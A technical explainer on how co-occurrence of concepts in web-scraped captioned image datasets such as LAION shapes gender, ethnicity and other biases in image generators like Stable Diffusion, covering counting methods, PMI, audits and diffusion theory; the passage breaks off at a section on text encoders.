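# Concept co-occurrence in training data and bias in image generators

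## What is concept co-occurrence, and why does it matter for image generators?

Concept co-occurrence means that two concepts appear in the same captioned image. A concept is anything that a word or part of a picture can represent, such as an object, an attribute, a role or a group of people. Image generators like Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which turn a written prompt into a picture, learn from enormous collections of captioned web images. In those collections, some pairs of concepts, such as engineers and men or boats and water, appear together far more often than others. The same pairs then appear together in generated images, including when the prompt mentions only one of the two concepts.

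The prompt "a photo of an engineer" leaves gender open, and researchers call such prompts underspecified. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) gave four generations of Stable Diffusion five gender-neutral prompts per occupation and collected 100 images of engineers from each generation. Men made up 96 to 97% of them, while about 16% of engineers in the United States are women. Software classified apparent gender from the faces. One author checked 50 images from across the study and agreed with the software on 48. That is a small sample, but errors at that rate could not turn an even split into 96%.

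Other generators show the same bias. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026) prompted Midjourney once for each of 67 occupations and got a man 55 times. When they described the role without naming it ("someone who helps people in hospital"), the share of men fell from 82% to 66%, so the occupation word itself seems to account for part of the skew.

People use generated images in advertisements and presentation slides, as Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) note in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They add that developers increasingly train other models on synthetic images, so a skew in one generator can pass to the next. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) cite user studies in which skewed images changed people's beliefs about the make-up of real groups.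 One of these studies, by Guilbeault and colleagues, dealt with online image search, so applying it to generators is an inference, though a modest one.

### From web pages to generated images

The best-documented training collection, LAION-5B, consists of images and captions from ordinary web pages. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for images with alt text, which screen readers read aloud and browsers display when an image fails to load. They used this text as the caption. They removed very short captions and very small files, scored how well each remaining caption matched its image, and dropped the poor matches, about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. That left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on subsets of these pairs.

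The proportion of women among the engineers in the training images depends on what web pages happened to contain, and nobody chose it. Duplicate images distort such proportions further. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicates in LAION-5B. The captions are also rough, and one reads, in full, "sun snow dog". A picture usually contains many more concepts than its caption names, and gender is often one of those left out.

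Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. In *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) describe two opposite processes, one that gradually turns data into noise and one that turns noise back into data. During training, a program mixes a random amount of noise into an image and gives the result to a neural network along with the caption. The network predicts the noise, and the program adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise, averaged over the examples. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, over a few dozen steps. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), the resulting samples "align with the distribution of the training dataset".

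Training minimizes the squared error averaged over all examples, so a pairing with 600 examples influences the network much more than a pairing with six. When the input allows several answers, the prediction with the smallest expected error is the average of those answers, weighted by how often each one occurs. Early in generation, the picture is almost all noise and the word "engineer" does not determine the gender, so the prediction leans towards the more common one. A network that had learned its data perfectly would produce men and women for a given caption in the same proportions as the training images with that caption, though real networks only approximate this.

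The text encoder converts the prompt into numbers the network can use. In the early versions of Stable Diffusion, the encoder is the text half of CLIP, an OpenAI model with one network for images and one for text. The two networks turn their inputs into lists of numbers of equal length, which places images and texts in one space. For a given image, CLIP computes the inner product of the image's list with the list of every candidate caption, then converts the results into probabilities (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *CLIP the Bias*). Training raises the probability of the true caption, so matching images and texts end up close together. The LAION team used this closeness to score its captions.

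CLIP therefore adds co-occurrence statistics from its own training data. OpenAI trained it on about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI collected them by searching for about 500,000 queries and keeping at most 20,000 pairs for each. The cap keeps a few popular concepts from dominating the dataset, but it doesn't control what appears alongside each concept. Developers often leave the encoder unchanged while they train the generator, which is why Smith and colleagues call it the first entry point for bias. If "doctor" is already closer to men than to women in CLIP's space, the generator starts with that association.

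The last piece is the guidance scale, a setting that says how strongly generation leans towards the prompt. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program combines them. In the standard form, which *Catastrophic Forgetting Resilient One-Shot Incremental Federated Learning* (2026) reproduces, the rule is

combined prediction = empty + w × (prompt − empty)

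where w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the empty terms cancel and the ordinary prediction for the prompt remains. At higher values each step overshoots in whatever direction separates "engineer" from no prompt at all. Users rarely leave w at 1. Girrbach and colleagues followed the developers' recommendations, 3.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, while Gupta and Brown set 7.5 throughout.

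### Counting a pair

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000,000 captioned images. The concept "nurse" appears in 1,000 of them, "woman" in 100,000, and both in 400. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Woman | No woman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| No nurse | 99,600 | 899,400 | 999,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |

The pair frequency of "nurse" and "woman" is 400, or 0.04% of the dataset. The conditional frequency is the share of images with one concept that also contain the other. Of the 1,000 nurse images, 400 (40%) contain a woman. Conditional frequency depends on which concept you start from, and it is easy to get this backwards. Of the 100,000 images with a woman, only 0.4% contain a nurse. The 40% is relevant to what a generator should produce for "a photo of a nurse", and the 0.4% to what it should produce for "a photo of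 a woman".

Whether 40% is a lot depends on how common women are in the dataset. They appear in 10% of all images, so if the two concepts were unrelated, about 100 nurse images would contain a woman. The actual number is 400, four times as many. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), a common measure of how strongly two concepts are associated. Although the pairing is much more frequent than chance would predict, most of the nurse images contain no woman.

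Both can be true if, for example, another 300,000 images show a man and no woman, and these include the 600 remaining nurse images. Women then appear in only a quarter of the images of people. This is representation bias, an imbalance in how often a group appears at all. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues define it as the largest gap between a group's actual share and a target share that the analyst chooses. With a target of one half, the gap is 25 percentage points.

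Association bias is an imbalance in how often a group appears together with another concept. The same paper defines it as the largest difference between a concept's frequency when the group is present and its frequency when the group is absent. Among the images of people, 0.4% of those with women show a nurse, compared with 0.2% of those with men. A woman in this dataset is therefore twice as likely as a man to appear as a nurse. This association raises women's share of the nurse images, but the dataset has so few women overall that most of the nurses are still men. The difference is only 0.2 percentage points, which looks negligible even though the rate doubles, so for rare concepts it is useful to look at ratios as well.

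Adding 200,000 images of women would repair the representation bias by giving women and men 300,000 images each. If 0.4% of the images of women still show nurses, the number of female nurses rises from 400 to 1,200, while the number of male nurses stays at 600. Women's share of the nurse images therefore rises from 40% to two thirds, which replaces a male majority with a female one.

A dataset can have equal numbers of women and men overall and still be heavily skewed in every occupation. For example, a dataset might have 500 images of nurses, 450 of them women, and 500 images of engineers, 50 of them women. That adds up to 500 women and 500 men, but a generator that learned the dataset faithfully would depict nine out of ten nurses as women and nine out of ten engineers as men.

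Real web data has both kinds of imbalance. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled 42% of the people detected in LAION-400M, a smaller LAION dataset, as men and 35% as women. A straight-line fit from gender–concept co-occurrence accounted for 60 to 70% of the variation in gender bias that the paper measured in CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

### Biased compared with what?

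Researchers need a baseline to judge whether the numbers of men and women in a set of images are biased, and they use three different ones. Some compare the images with an equal split between women and men, whatever the occupation. Others use real-world statistics, most often US workforce figures. The third baseline is the training data, and comparing the images with it shows whether the generator has copied the proportions it learned from or changed them.

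The measured bias in images of nurses depends heavily on the baseline. Gupta and Brown found that 65% of the nurses generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 were women. That is 15 points above an even split but 22 points below the US workforce, where women hold 87% of registered nursing jobs. If the model had learned from the toy dataset in the table, where 40% of nurses are women, the same output would be 25 points above its training data. A correction that moved the images towards an even split would move them further from the actual workforce.

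The measurements are less certain than these differences suggest. For a group of nursing jobs, Girrbach and colleagues got about 96% women, averaged over five newer models. Gupta and Brown got 58% from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, one of those five. The two teams used different prompts, image sizes and gender classifiers, and neither team explains the gap. At 96%, the images would also show a higher share of women than the workforce has, and comparing them with either of the first two baselines would lead to the same conclusion.

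Another difficulty with real-world statistics is that somebody has to decide which one a prompt corresponds to. Women make up 48% of scientists in the broad US category that Gupta and Brown used, but only about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. The models produced between 1% and 18% women for "scientist", which is far below the share in the broad category, though the upper end is close to the share among physicists. These figures also cover only the US, while people use the generators everywhere.

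Comparisons with the training data also depend on which images one counts. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) gives an example in which 10% of the generated engineers are women. Among all training images with "engineer" in the caption, the share is 25%, so the generator appears to exaggerate the skew, which is called bias amplification. But the prompts contain no gender words, and among the training images whose captions also contain none, the share is 10%, so this comparison shows no amplification.

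The choice of baseline should depend on the question. Researchers can only tell whether a skew came from the data or the model by comparing the generated images with the training data, and most of the evidence on co-occurrence concerns this question. That comparison cannot establish what the images ought to look like. Seshadri and colleagues note that a model that merely preserves the bias in its data may still be undesirable. Equal shares and workforce figures are two possible standards for what the images should look like, and counting cannot determine which one to use.

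### Neutral pairings

The same arithmetic applies to concepts unrelated to gender, such as "boat" and "water". If 950 of 1,000 boat images contain water, a generator that has learned this will add water to "a photo of a boat", which is what most users had in mind. This becomes a problem when someone asks for a boat in a living room, because the generator may still add water.

Girrbach and colleagues went beyond occupations to everyday activities, places and objects. They analysed 2.29 million images generated from prompts that began with "a person" or a similarly neutral phrase. Women appeared in about 88% of the images for baby care, 8% of those for car maintenance, and 26% of those for prompts that paired a person with a vehicle.

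For neutral pairs, there is direct evidence from CLIP. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that the more often two concepts appeared together in LAION-400M captions, relative to chance, the more accurately CLIP models trained on that dataset classified images containing both. LLaVA, a chatbot that takes in images through CLIP, showed a related fault. When asked about concepts that often go together, it tended to answer "Yes" whether or not that was correct.

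## How are pairings counted, and which ones are skewed in web data?

Researchers count pairings in the captions, in the images, or in both. Captions take far less computing power to search. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) puts the images of LAION-400M at about 10 terabytes and the text at about 60 gigabytes, small enough for a laptop. But captions leave out much of what the pictures show, and for some pairings the two methods can give opposite results.

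### Counting words in captions

In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie counted pairs of common words in the captions of LAION-400M. They removed stopwords such as "the" and "of" and reduced each remaining word to its dictionary form, so that "nurses" and "nurse" count as one concept. They kept the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times. Then they counted the captions containing each word and the captions containing each pair, regardless of word order or distance. For example, the caption "sun snow dog" adds one to the counts for sun–snow, sun–dog and snow–dog.

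A list of 21,718 words allows about 236 million different pairs. Many of them never occur, even in 400 million captions.

Words and concepts don't always match one to one. For a concept of several words, such as "brushing teeth", *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) looks up each word separately and keeps the captions that contain all of them. Ambiguous words also need filtering by meaning, because a search for "crane" returns captions about both birds and construction machines. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* collects synonyms for each concept, retrieves the matching captions, and then has a language model judge whether the word has the intended meaning in each one.

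### Measuring association with PMI

Two common words will share many captions even if nothing connects them. PMI corrects for this by comparing the pair's frequency with chance:

PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a) is the number of captions containing a, divided by the number of captions in the dataset. P(b) and P(a, b) have the same denominator. If the two concepts are independent, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. The PMI is positive if they appear together more often than expected by chance, and negative if less often.

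For "nurse" and "woman" in the toy dataset, the ratio is 0.0004 / (0.001 × 0.1) = 4, and its natural logarithm is 1.39. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which would give 2 for the same data, so values from different papers can be compared directly only if they use the same base.

Most nurse images in the toy dataset show men, but only because the dataset has three times as many images of men as of women. PMI corrects for this imbalance. Men would appear in 300 of the nurse images by chance and actually appear in 600, so their ratio is 2 and their PMI is 0.69, well below the 1.39 for women. However, the conditional frequency of women among nurse images, 40%, is still the relevant number for predicting what a generator will draw.

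Qu and Xie's printed formula divides by the number of concepts and the number of possible pairs, whereas the usual definition divides by the number of captions. This shifts every value by the same constant, so the ranking of the pairs and any correlation with a model's accuracy stay the same, but a value of zero no longer indicates independence.

PMI gives excessive scores to pairs that involve rare words, as Role and Nadif (2011) note in *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures*. Suppose two words appear in two captions each, out of a million, and share one caption. The number of shared captions expected by chance is 0.000004, so the ratio is 250,000 and the PMI is 12.4. That is nine times the score for the 400 images of female nurses, but it depends on a single caption, which might be a typing error or a duplicate.

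The minimum of 10,000 occurrences removes the worst cases. Qu and Xie also smoothed the counts by adding 1 for each pair and 10,000 for each word. Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero for pairs that never occur together. Adding 10,000 has little effect on a common word like "woman", but it doubles the count of a word that barely meets the minimum, which lowers that word's PMI values by about 0.69.

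Another option is Ducher's Z, which has fixed limits of −1 and 1. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) used it in *Unmasking LAION-5B*. For a positive association, Z is the excess over chance divided by the largest excess that the two frequencies allow. In the toy example, 300 more nurse images contain women than expected by chance. If every nurse image contained a woman, the excess would be 900, so Z is 300/900, or 0.33. Z still becomes unreliable for small groups, and the team left out any group below 1% of the dataset.

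### What captions leave out

Captions often don't describe their pictures, so counting words can miscount what the pictures show. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) reports that concepts were visible, on average, in only 60% of the images whose captions mentioned them. Udandarao and colleagues used a much looser test, counting a pair as mismatched only if its image and caption had no concept in common. Such pairs made up 5% of LAION-400M and 36% of YFCC-15M, a collection from the photo site Flickr.

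Captions also make the opposite error of omitting a visible concept, which is harder to correct because it follows a pattern. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) examined 500 photographs in which annotators had labelled nearly everything. Each photograph had about eight main objects, and its caption mentioned 2.7 of them on average. People leave out small things in the background, but they also leave out whatever is typical, a pattern researchers call reporting bias. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) shows a photograph of a yellow Vespa whose caption mentions the colour and one of yellow bananas whose caption does not.

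Reporting bias can make the rarer pairing look more common in captions. In an invented example, 1,000 images show bananas, 950 of them yellow and 50 green, and people mention the colour for 2% of the yellow bananas and 60% of the green ones. The captions then mention 19 yellow bananas and 30 green ones. Green bananas look more common in the caption count, but a generator also learns from the pictures, which mostly show yellow ones. People also tend to leave out gender when it is expected, so a search for captions with both "nurse" and "woman" misses many pictures of female nurses.

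Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, explain the pattern with the conversational maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that speakers give as much information as the situation calls for and no more. Someone who posts a picture of six cats has little reason to count them. The team searched LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, for words that express number, position, time or negation, then checked samples of 100 by hand. Number words appeared in 8.8% of captions, but they estimated that only 1.7% of captions counted something visible. For positions such as "left of", the estimate was 0.1%. By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. A larger crawl wouldn't change these proportions much, since caption writers would have the same habits.

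Captions written by models omit less than alt text does. A language model wrote part of the training text for the chatbot LLaVA-1.5. Kamath and colleagues estimated that 4.7% of the examples in that text describe a position and 6.0% count something, which is many times the share in LAION but still a small minority. Developers of newer generators often train on synthetic captions, so the original alt text is a poorer record of what those generators learned from.

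Caption counts are most reliable for objects that people bother to name and least reliable for attributes they take for granted. Qu and Xie acknowledge that they use words as a stand-in for visual concepts without having validated this against human-annotated images. Udandarao and colleagues partly addressed this problem by running RAM++, an image-tagging model, over the images with a list of 4,029 concepts and counting a concept only if it appeared in both the image and the caption. This removes false mentions but still misses attributes that captions leave out, such as the yellow of a banana.

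### Counting people in images

Captions usually omit the gender and ethnicity of the people pictured, so auditing social pairings requires examining the images. To annotate LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues first used the object detector YOLO11 to draw a box around each person it found. They set its confidence threshold low to miss few people. One annotator then checked 200 images and found 82.5% of them correct. Another 10% had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5% were missing a box for someone. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic gender labels no longer matched human ones reliably. That left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images.

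Large multimodal models, which accept images and answer in text, can label gender well, but some of the detected boxes contain several people or give no clear cues. The team therefore trained its own classifier to handle such cases. Three multimodal models first labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". The team selected 25,000 of these boxes for each label, and all three models had agreed on nearly all of them. It trained the classifier on most of the selected boxes and then used it to label the whole dataset.

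For ethnicity, the team added a step, searching the captions for countries and terms related to each of seven categories (Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White). The three models then labelled a million of the resulting images per category. Images to which all three assigned the same label were eligible for the training set, which held 25,000 images for each category and another 25,000 with no visible cues.

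The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of the held-out boxes. That overstates its general accuracy, because the held-out boxes came from the same selection of clear cases. It scored 95% on Phase and 90% on FACET, two datasets with human labels, and these scores are probably a better guide to ordinary pictures. Some of the apparent errors on FACET may be due to wrong labels, since several other models disagreed with about the same proportion of the labels. The ethnicity classifier was right on 87.4% of its own held-out images.

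A more informative test compared the classifier with people. Two annotators labelled 648 images by hand, and the team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would arise by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For ethnicity, the average kappa was 0.638 between the classifier and the annotators and 0.654 between the two annotators, so the classifier agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Neither value is high, and a better classifier would not raise the first much, because the annotators often disagreed. They disagreed most over who looks White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over East Asian and Southeast Asian faces. For gender, the classifier never labelled someone a man when the annotators saw a woman, or the reverse,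 but it sometimes guessed from clothing when a person was mostly hidden.

These labels record perceived gender and ethnicity, or how a person looks to an observer. They can support claims about how a dataset depicts groups, but not about how any individual identifies. Perceived traits are the right thing to measure when studying generators, since a generator also learns from appearance alone. Because the labels have only two gender categories, the counts don't distinguish non-binary people. Girrbach and colleagues make the person boxes public but share the demographic labels only on request, and they ban using the labels for purposes such as surveillance.

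### Who appears in LAION

In LAION-400M, 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, so men make up 55% of the boxes with a definite gender. Only 17% of the images show men and women together. In most pictures of people, the caption is therefore paired with only one gender, which gives a model many chances to associate the caption's words with that gender.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues detected 79,902 faces in a random sample of LAION-5B images and ran two widely used face classifiers on them. FairFace classified between 57% and 61% of the faces as men, depending on the language of the captions, while DeepFace classified more than 70% as men. Sampling error is about half a percentage point, so nearly all of the gap comes from the classifiers. Men are clearly in the majority, but the size of that majority is uncertain by ten points or more, and an audit with a single classifier would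 not have revealed this uncertainty.

The two audits give similar results for ethnicity. Girrbach and colleagues labelled 28% of the boxes White, about four times as many as the next largest group, Black. More than half of the boxes had no clear label, so White people make up over half of the clearly labelled boxes. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found a White share of 50 to 60%.

Age and gender are also paired in the LAION-5B faces. According to FairFace, women are overrepresented among people under 30 and men among people over 30. DeepFace shows the same pattern with the dividing line at 40, consistent with its higher age estimates overall. A generator trained on these images therefore gets many examples of young women and comparatively few of older women.

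### Crime, mood and themes

Girrbach and colleagues searched the LAION-400M captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "burglar", "fraud" and "terrorist". They set aside images with mixed or unclear groups and compared each group's share of the remainder with its share of the dataset as a whole. That comparison is the same ratio that PMI uses, so the published percentages convert easily:

| Group | Change with crime words | Ratio | PMI |
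|---|---|---|---|
| Men | +57% | 1.57 | 0.45 |
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 3.06 | 1.12 |
| Black | +51% | 1.51 | 0.41 |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| Latino | +19% | 1.19 | 0.17 |
| South Asian | +13% | 1.13 | 0.12 |
| White | −22% | 0.78 | −0.25 |
| East Asian | −22% | 0.78 | −0.25 |

Each change is relative to the group's baseline share, and these shares differ widely. If men make up 55% of the baseline, as they do among the labelled boxes, a rise of 57% takes them to about 86% of the crime images. Middle Eastern people start from a small share, so they remain a minority even after it triples. As with the toy nurses, a group can be strongly associated with a concept without making up most of its images. White people would still be the largest group in the crime images after a fall of 22%, because the dataset contains so many of them.

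A person pictured with a crime word in the caption also isn't necessarily a criminal. The list includes "prosecution", "arrest" and "assault", so some of the people will be lawyers, police officers or victims, and "battery" presumably brings in some pictures of people holding electronics. The counts can't separate what happens in the world from what publishers choose to illustrate. Men commit most crimes, so even an accurate set of news photographs would show some association between crime words and men. The pairing can still do harm, because training connects the caption's words with the whole picture and carries no information about who did what.

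The sentiment of the captions follows a similar pattern. The team scored the alt-text captions with VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative a text is from its words, and left out the neutral ones. Of the remaining captions, 33% were negative for pictures of men, compared with 21% for pictures of women. Among ethnic groups, pictures of Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions, at 40%. Trained sentiment classifiers showed the same overall pattern, so the result does not depend on VADER's word list.

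In the faces from LAION-5B, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that men were overrepresented among angry faces (Z = 0.42) and women among happy ones (Z = 0.19). Both values barely changed when the data was resampled 1,000 times, but resampling only tests whether the result depends on which faces happened to be chosen. The program that classified the expressions was right on 66% of its own test images. If it labels men's faces as angry more readily than women's faces with the same expression, some of the association comes from the program.

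The researchers decided in advance to look for pairings with crime and mood. To find other pairings, Girrbach and colleagues had a multimodal model describe each detected person. They grouped the descriptions by theme using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a text down into a small number of recurring features, and matched the features to a list of 2,392 topics. Then they computed the PMI between each topic and each combination of gender and ethnicity.

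The highest-scoring topics for Black men included basketball, football and assault. For Middle Eastern men they included Islam, firearms and the military, and for Southeast Asian women, fruit, vegetables and markets. For White women they included beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers, and for White men, ice hockey, ageing and management. According to the paper, the generic topics among these, such as ageing and flowers, are a sign that White people are the default in the dataset. Across all groups, sports came up more often for men and culture more often for women.

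These themes are weaker evidence than the crime counts. The descriptions came from a model, so that model may have introduced some of the pattern. Some regional themes are also close to circular, because the team found its training examples for ethnicity by searching for countries and related terms. A classifier trained this way may label someone South Asian partly because of cues like dress, which would make cricket and kabaddi, a South Asian team sport, score high. A few results are plainly noise, such as "volcanic eruption", which ranks third for Black women for no known reason. The method is useful for suggesting pairings to count directly.

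### The long tail

Udandarao and colleagues found that over two thirds of the concepts they counted occur at almost negligible frequencies, while a small number account for a large part of the data, a pattern known as a long-tailed distribution. The rarest concepts across their datasets included eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Their list probably understates the tail, because it came from existing test sets and so contained only concepts that someone had already thought worth testing.

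As concepts get rarer, pairs of them get rarer much faster. If two unrelated concepts each appear in one image out of 10,000, a dataset of 400 million images has 40,000 examples of each, but only about four images would contain both by chance. A model can therefore be trained on many examples of each concept and almost none of the combination. Many of the prompts that generators get wrong fail for this reason.

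Short captions also limit the number of pairings, since three concepts form only three pairs while ten would form 45. In *ConceptMix*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4o to check 1,000 LAION captions for eight kinds of concept, such as objects, colours, shapes and spatial relationships. The 882 captions that mentioned an object contained 2.75 kinds on average, and none contained more than six. The average number of individual concepts must be somewhat higher, because a caption that lists only three animals counts as having one kind.

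Colours appeared in 476 of those captions, shapes in 24 and spatial relationships in 20. The last figure is 2.3% of the 882 captions, far above the 0.1% that Kamath and colleagues estimated for spatial language. Kamath and colleagues searched for a fixed list of prepositions and required the relationship to be visible in the image, while GPT-4o was given only the text and could accept any wording. By either count, a model trained on these captions gets few examples of text describing where one object is in relation to another.

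### Which datasets can still be inspected?

LAION distributes captions and links, so users have to download the pictures from the original websites. LAION-5B went offline in 2023 after researchers reported harmful content, and a cleaned version followed in 2024. Its captions remain searchable, but the pictures are disappearing. When Girrbach and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M in September 2022, they recovered 90.7% of it. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tried 1,004,277 links from the 2024 version of LAION-5B and obtained 464,161 images, or 46%.

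The missing images are a problem even for an audit that needs only a sample. If news sites delete pictures sooner than online shops do, the surviving half will have a smaller share of crime scenes and a larger share of product photographs than the data Stable Diffusion learned from. This makes older copies, like the one from 2022, increasingly valuable.

One recent alternative is *MONET*, which Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) built for training image generators. It has 103.8 million image-text pairs from LAION, a similar web collection called COYO-700M, and several smaller open datasets. About 13% of the images are synthetic. The release includes detected objects, face boxes and a compressed encoding of every image, so researchers can start counting without running their own detector. The team also used a multimodal model to audit about 5 million of the images. The audit found that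 European and North American settings were dominant and very light and very dark skin were underrepresented, but men and women were roughly balanced. That balance might come from the extensive filtering, the sources other than LAION, or the labelling model, but the audit doesn't show which.

MONET also shows how much the count depends on the tool. People account for 35.3% of its content when counted with the object detector, but 22.5% when counted with CLIP, which used a much longer list of categories.

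For many commercial and open-weight generators, nothing comparable is available. Aubin and colleagues compared a model trained on MONET with DALL-E 3, FLUX.1, Qwen-Image and others, and they describe many of these competitors as trained on closed data. OpenAI has not released the image-text pairs behind the original CLIP either, so even a generator trained on public images may contain an encoder whose training data outsiders can't count. The developers of Qwen-Image published the shares of broad categories, including 12.9% people and 27.4% design, but these totals don't measure how often concepts appear together. For example, a dataset with 12.9% people could have any proportion of women among its nurses.

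Open datasets can partly stand in for closed ones. Udandarao and colleagues compared four datasets with very different sizes and collection methods, and found that their concept frequencies correlated at between 0.63 and 0.97. A concept that is rare in one crawl of the web is therefore usually rare in the others. But these correlations cover only single concepts, and two datasets with the same number of nurses and the same number of women may still pair them differently. Datasets also differ because developers select what goes into them. For example, design images make up 9.3% of MONET, about a third of their share in Qwen-Image's data.

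## How do frequencies in the data become frequencies in the images?

When a prompt doesn't specify a person's gender, the generator has to supply one, and a basic rule of probability links how it does so to the counts in its training data.

### Filling in what the prompt leaves open

Write p(image | prompt) for the probability that a generator produces a particular image from a given prompt. If the prompt leaves an attribute open, this probability splits into a sum over the attribute's possible values:

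p(image | prompt) = Σ p(attribute | prompt) × p(image | attribute, prompt)

For gender, the sum has one term for women and one for men. In each term, p(attribute | prompt) is how often that gender appears for the prompt, and p(image | attribute, prompt) describes what the images look like when it does.

The equation holds for every generator, including a bad one. It becomes a prediction only if the generator matches its training data, because p(attribute | prompt) is then the conditional frequency in that data. For the toy dataset, that gives

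p(image | nurse) = 0.4 × p(image | woman, nurse) + 0.6 × p(image | man, nurse)

In 100 generated pictures you would expect about 40 women, give or take five by chance.

A diffusion model arrives at these proportions gradually. At the start the picture is pure noise, which fits a woman and a man equally well, so the chance of ending up with a woman is 40%. Suppose that after some steps the faint outlines are three times as likely to come from a picture of a female nurse as from one of a male nurse. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a woman rises to

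(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.67

In other runs the outlines favour a man, and the chance of a woman falls. By the last step, that chance is close to 0 or 1. The rises and falls cancel out over many runs, so 40% of them end with a woman.

*Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect frequencies in the images to match those in the data. At every noise level, a network that removes noise with the smallest possible squared error also gives the direction in which images become more probable. A theorem by Chen and colleagues uses the total squared error in those directions, over the whole process, to bound how far the distribution of generated images can be from the training distribution. A network with small errors therefore gets the proportions nearly right. The guarantee is weaker for rare prompts, because the error is an average over the training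 data, and a network can do badly on a few hundred images out of millions without raising that average much.

Correcting one attribute in the prompt can make another more skewed. When the user writes "a photo of a female nurse", the sum over gender shrinks to a single term, and age, ethnicity and everything else come only from the pictures of female nurses. Suppose 80% of the female nurses in the toy dataset look younger than 30, compared with 40% of the male ones. The prompt "nurse" then produces a young person 56% of the time (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4), and "female nurse" does so 80% of the time.

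In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) found that the prompt "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. They tested eight recent generators on 1,024 prompts, using a bias score that ignores any attribute the prompt states. The score still rose when they added one demographic attribute to a prompt that named only an occupation.

The wording of the captions also matters, as in Seshadri and colleagues' engineer example. Suppose the captions for half of the 600 male nurses say "male nurse", and those for all the other nurses just say "nurse". The plain captions then cover 400 women and 300 men, so a generator that matched its data would produce 57% women for "nurse" instead of 40%.

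### Do trained generators match their data?

The cleanest test is to train a generator without any text, on images with labelled attributes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* with two datasets, one of celebrity faces with 40 labelled attributes and one of clothes with 26. They generated 10,000 images at a time and used the same classifier to label these images and real ones held back from training. For each attribute, they calculated the absolute difference between its frequency in the generated images and in the real ones, then averaged these differences.

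For attributes that are clearly present or absent, the average difference fell to 0.71 percentage points for faces and 0.98 for clothes. For attributes on a spectrum, it never fell below 3.25 and 4.73 points. Some of this larger gap comes from labelling. The classifier has to split a spectrum at some threshold, and in these cases the threshold fell where most images lie, so a slight change in the images moved many of them across it.

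By this standard, the model would reproduce the 40% in the toy example to within a few percentage points. But a smaller diffusion model in the same study had much larger gaps, although its pictures were only slightly worse, so good-looking images don't guarantee correct proportions.

Other experiments found a looser match. In *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, Perera and Patel (2023) trained face generators on balanced data, but the generated faces were unbalanced, and how unbalanced depended on the dataset and its size. They suspected that some of the networks were too complex for the data and had overfitted. In their experiments, generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator, stayed closer to the data than diffusion models did, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the reverse. In *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026), the trained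 network itself had a class imbalance of roughly 10 to 15%, before the sampling procedure had any effect. It is reasonable to assume, as a first approximation, that a large, well-trained network matches its data, but this has to be tested each time.

### The text encoder as a second source

The image network receives only the text encoder's version of the prompt, so it works with p(attribute | encoded prompt).

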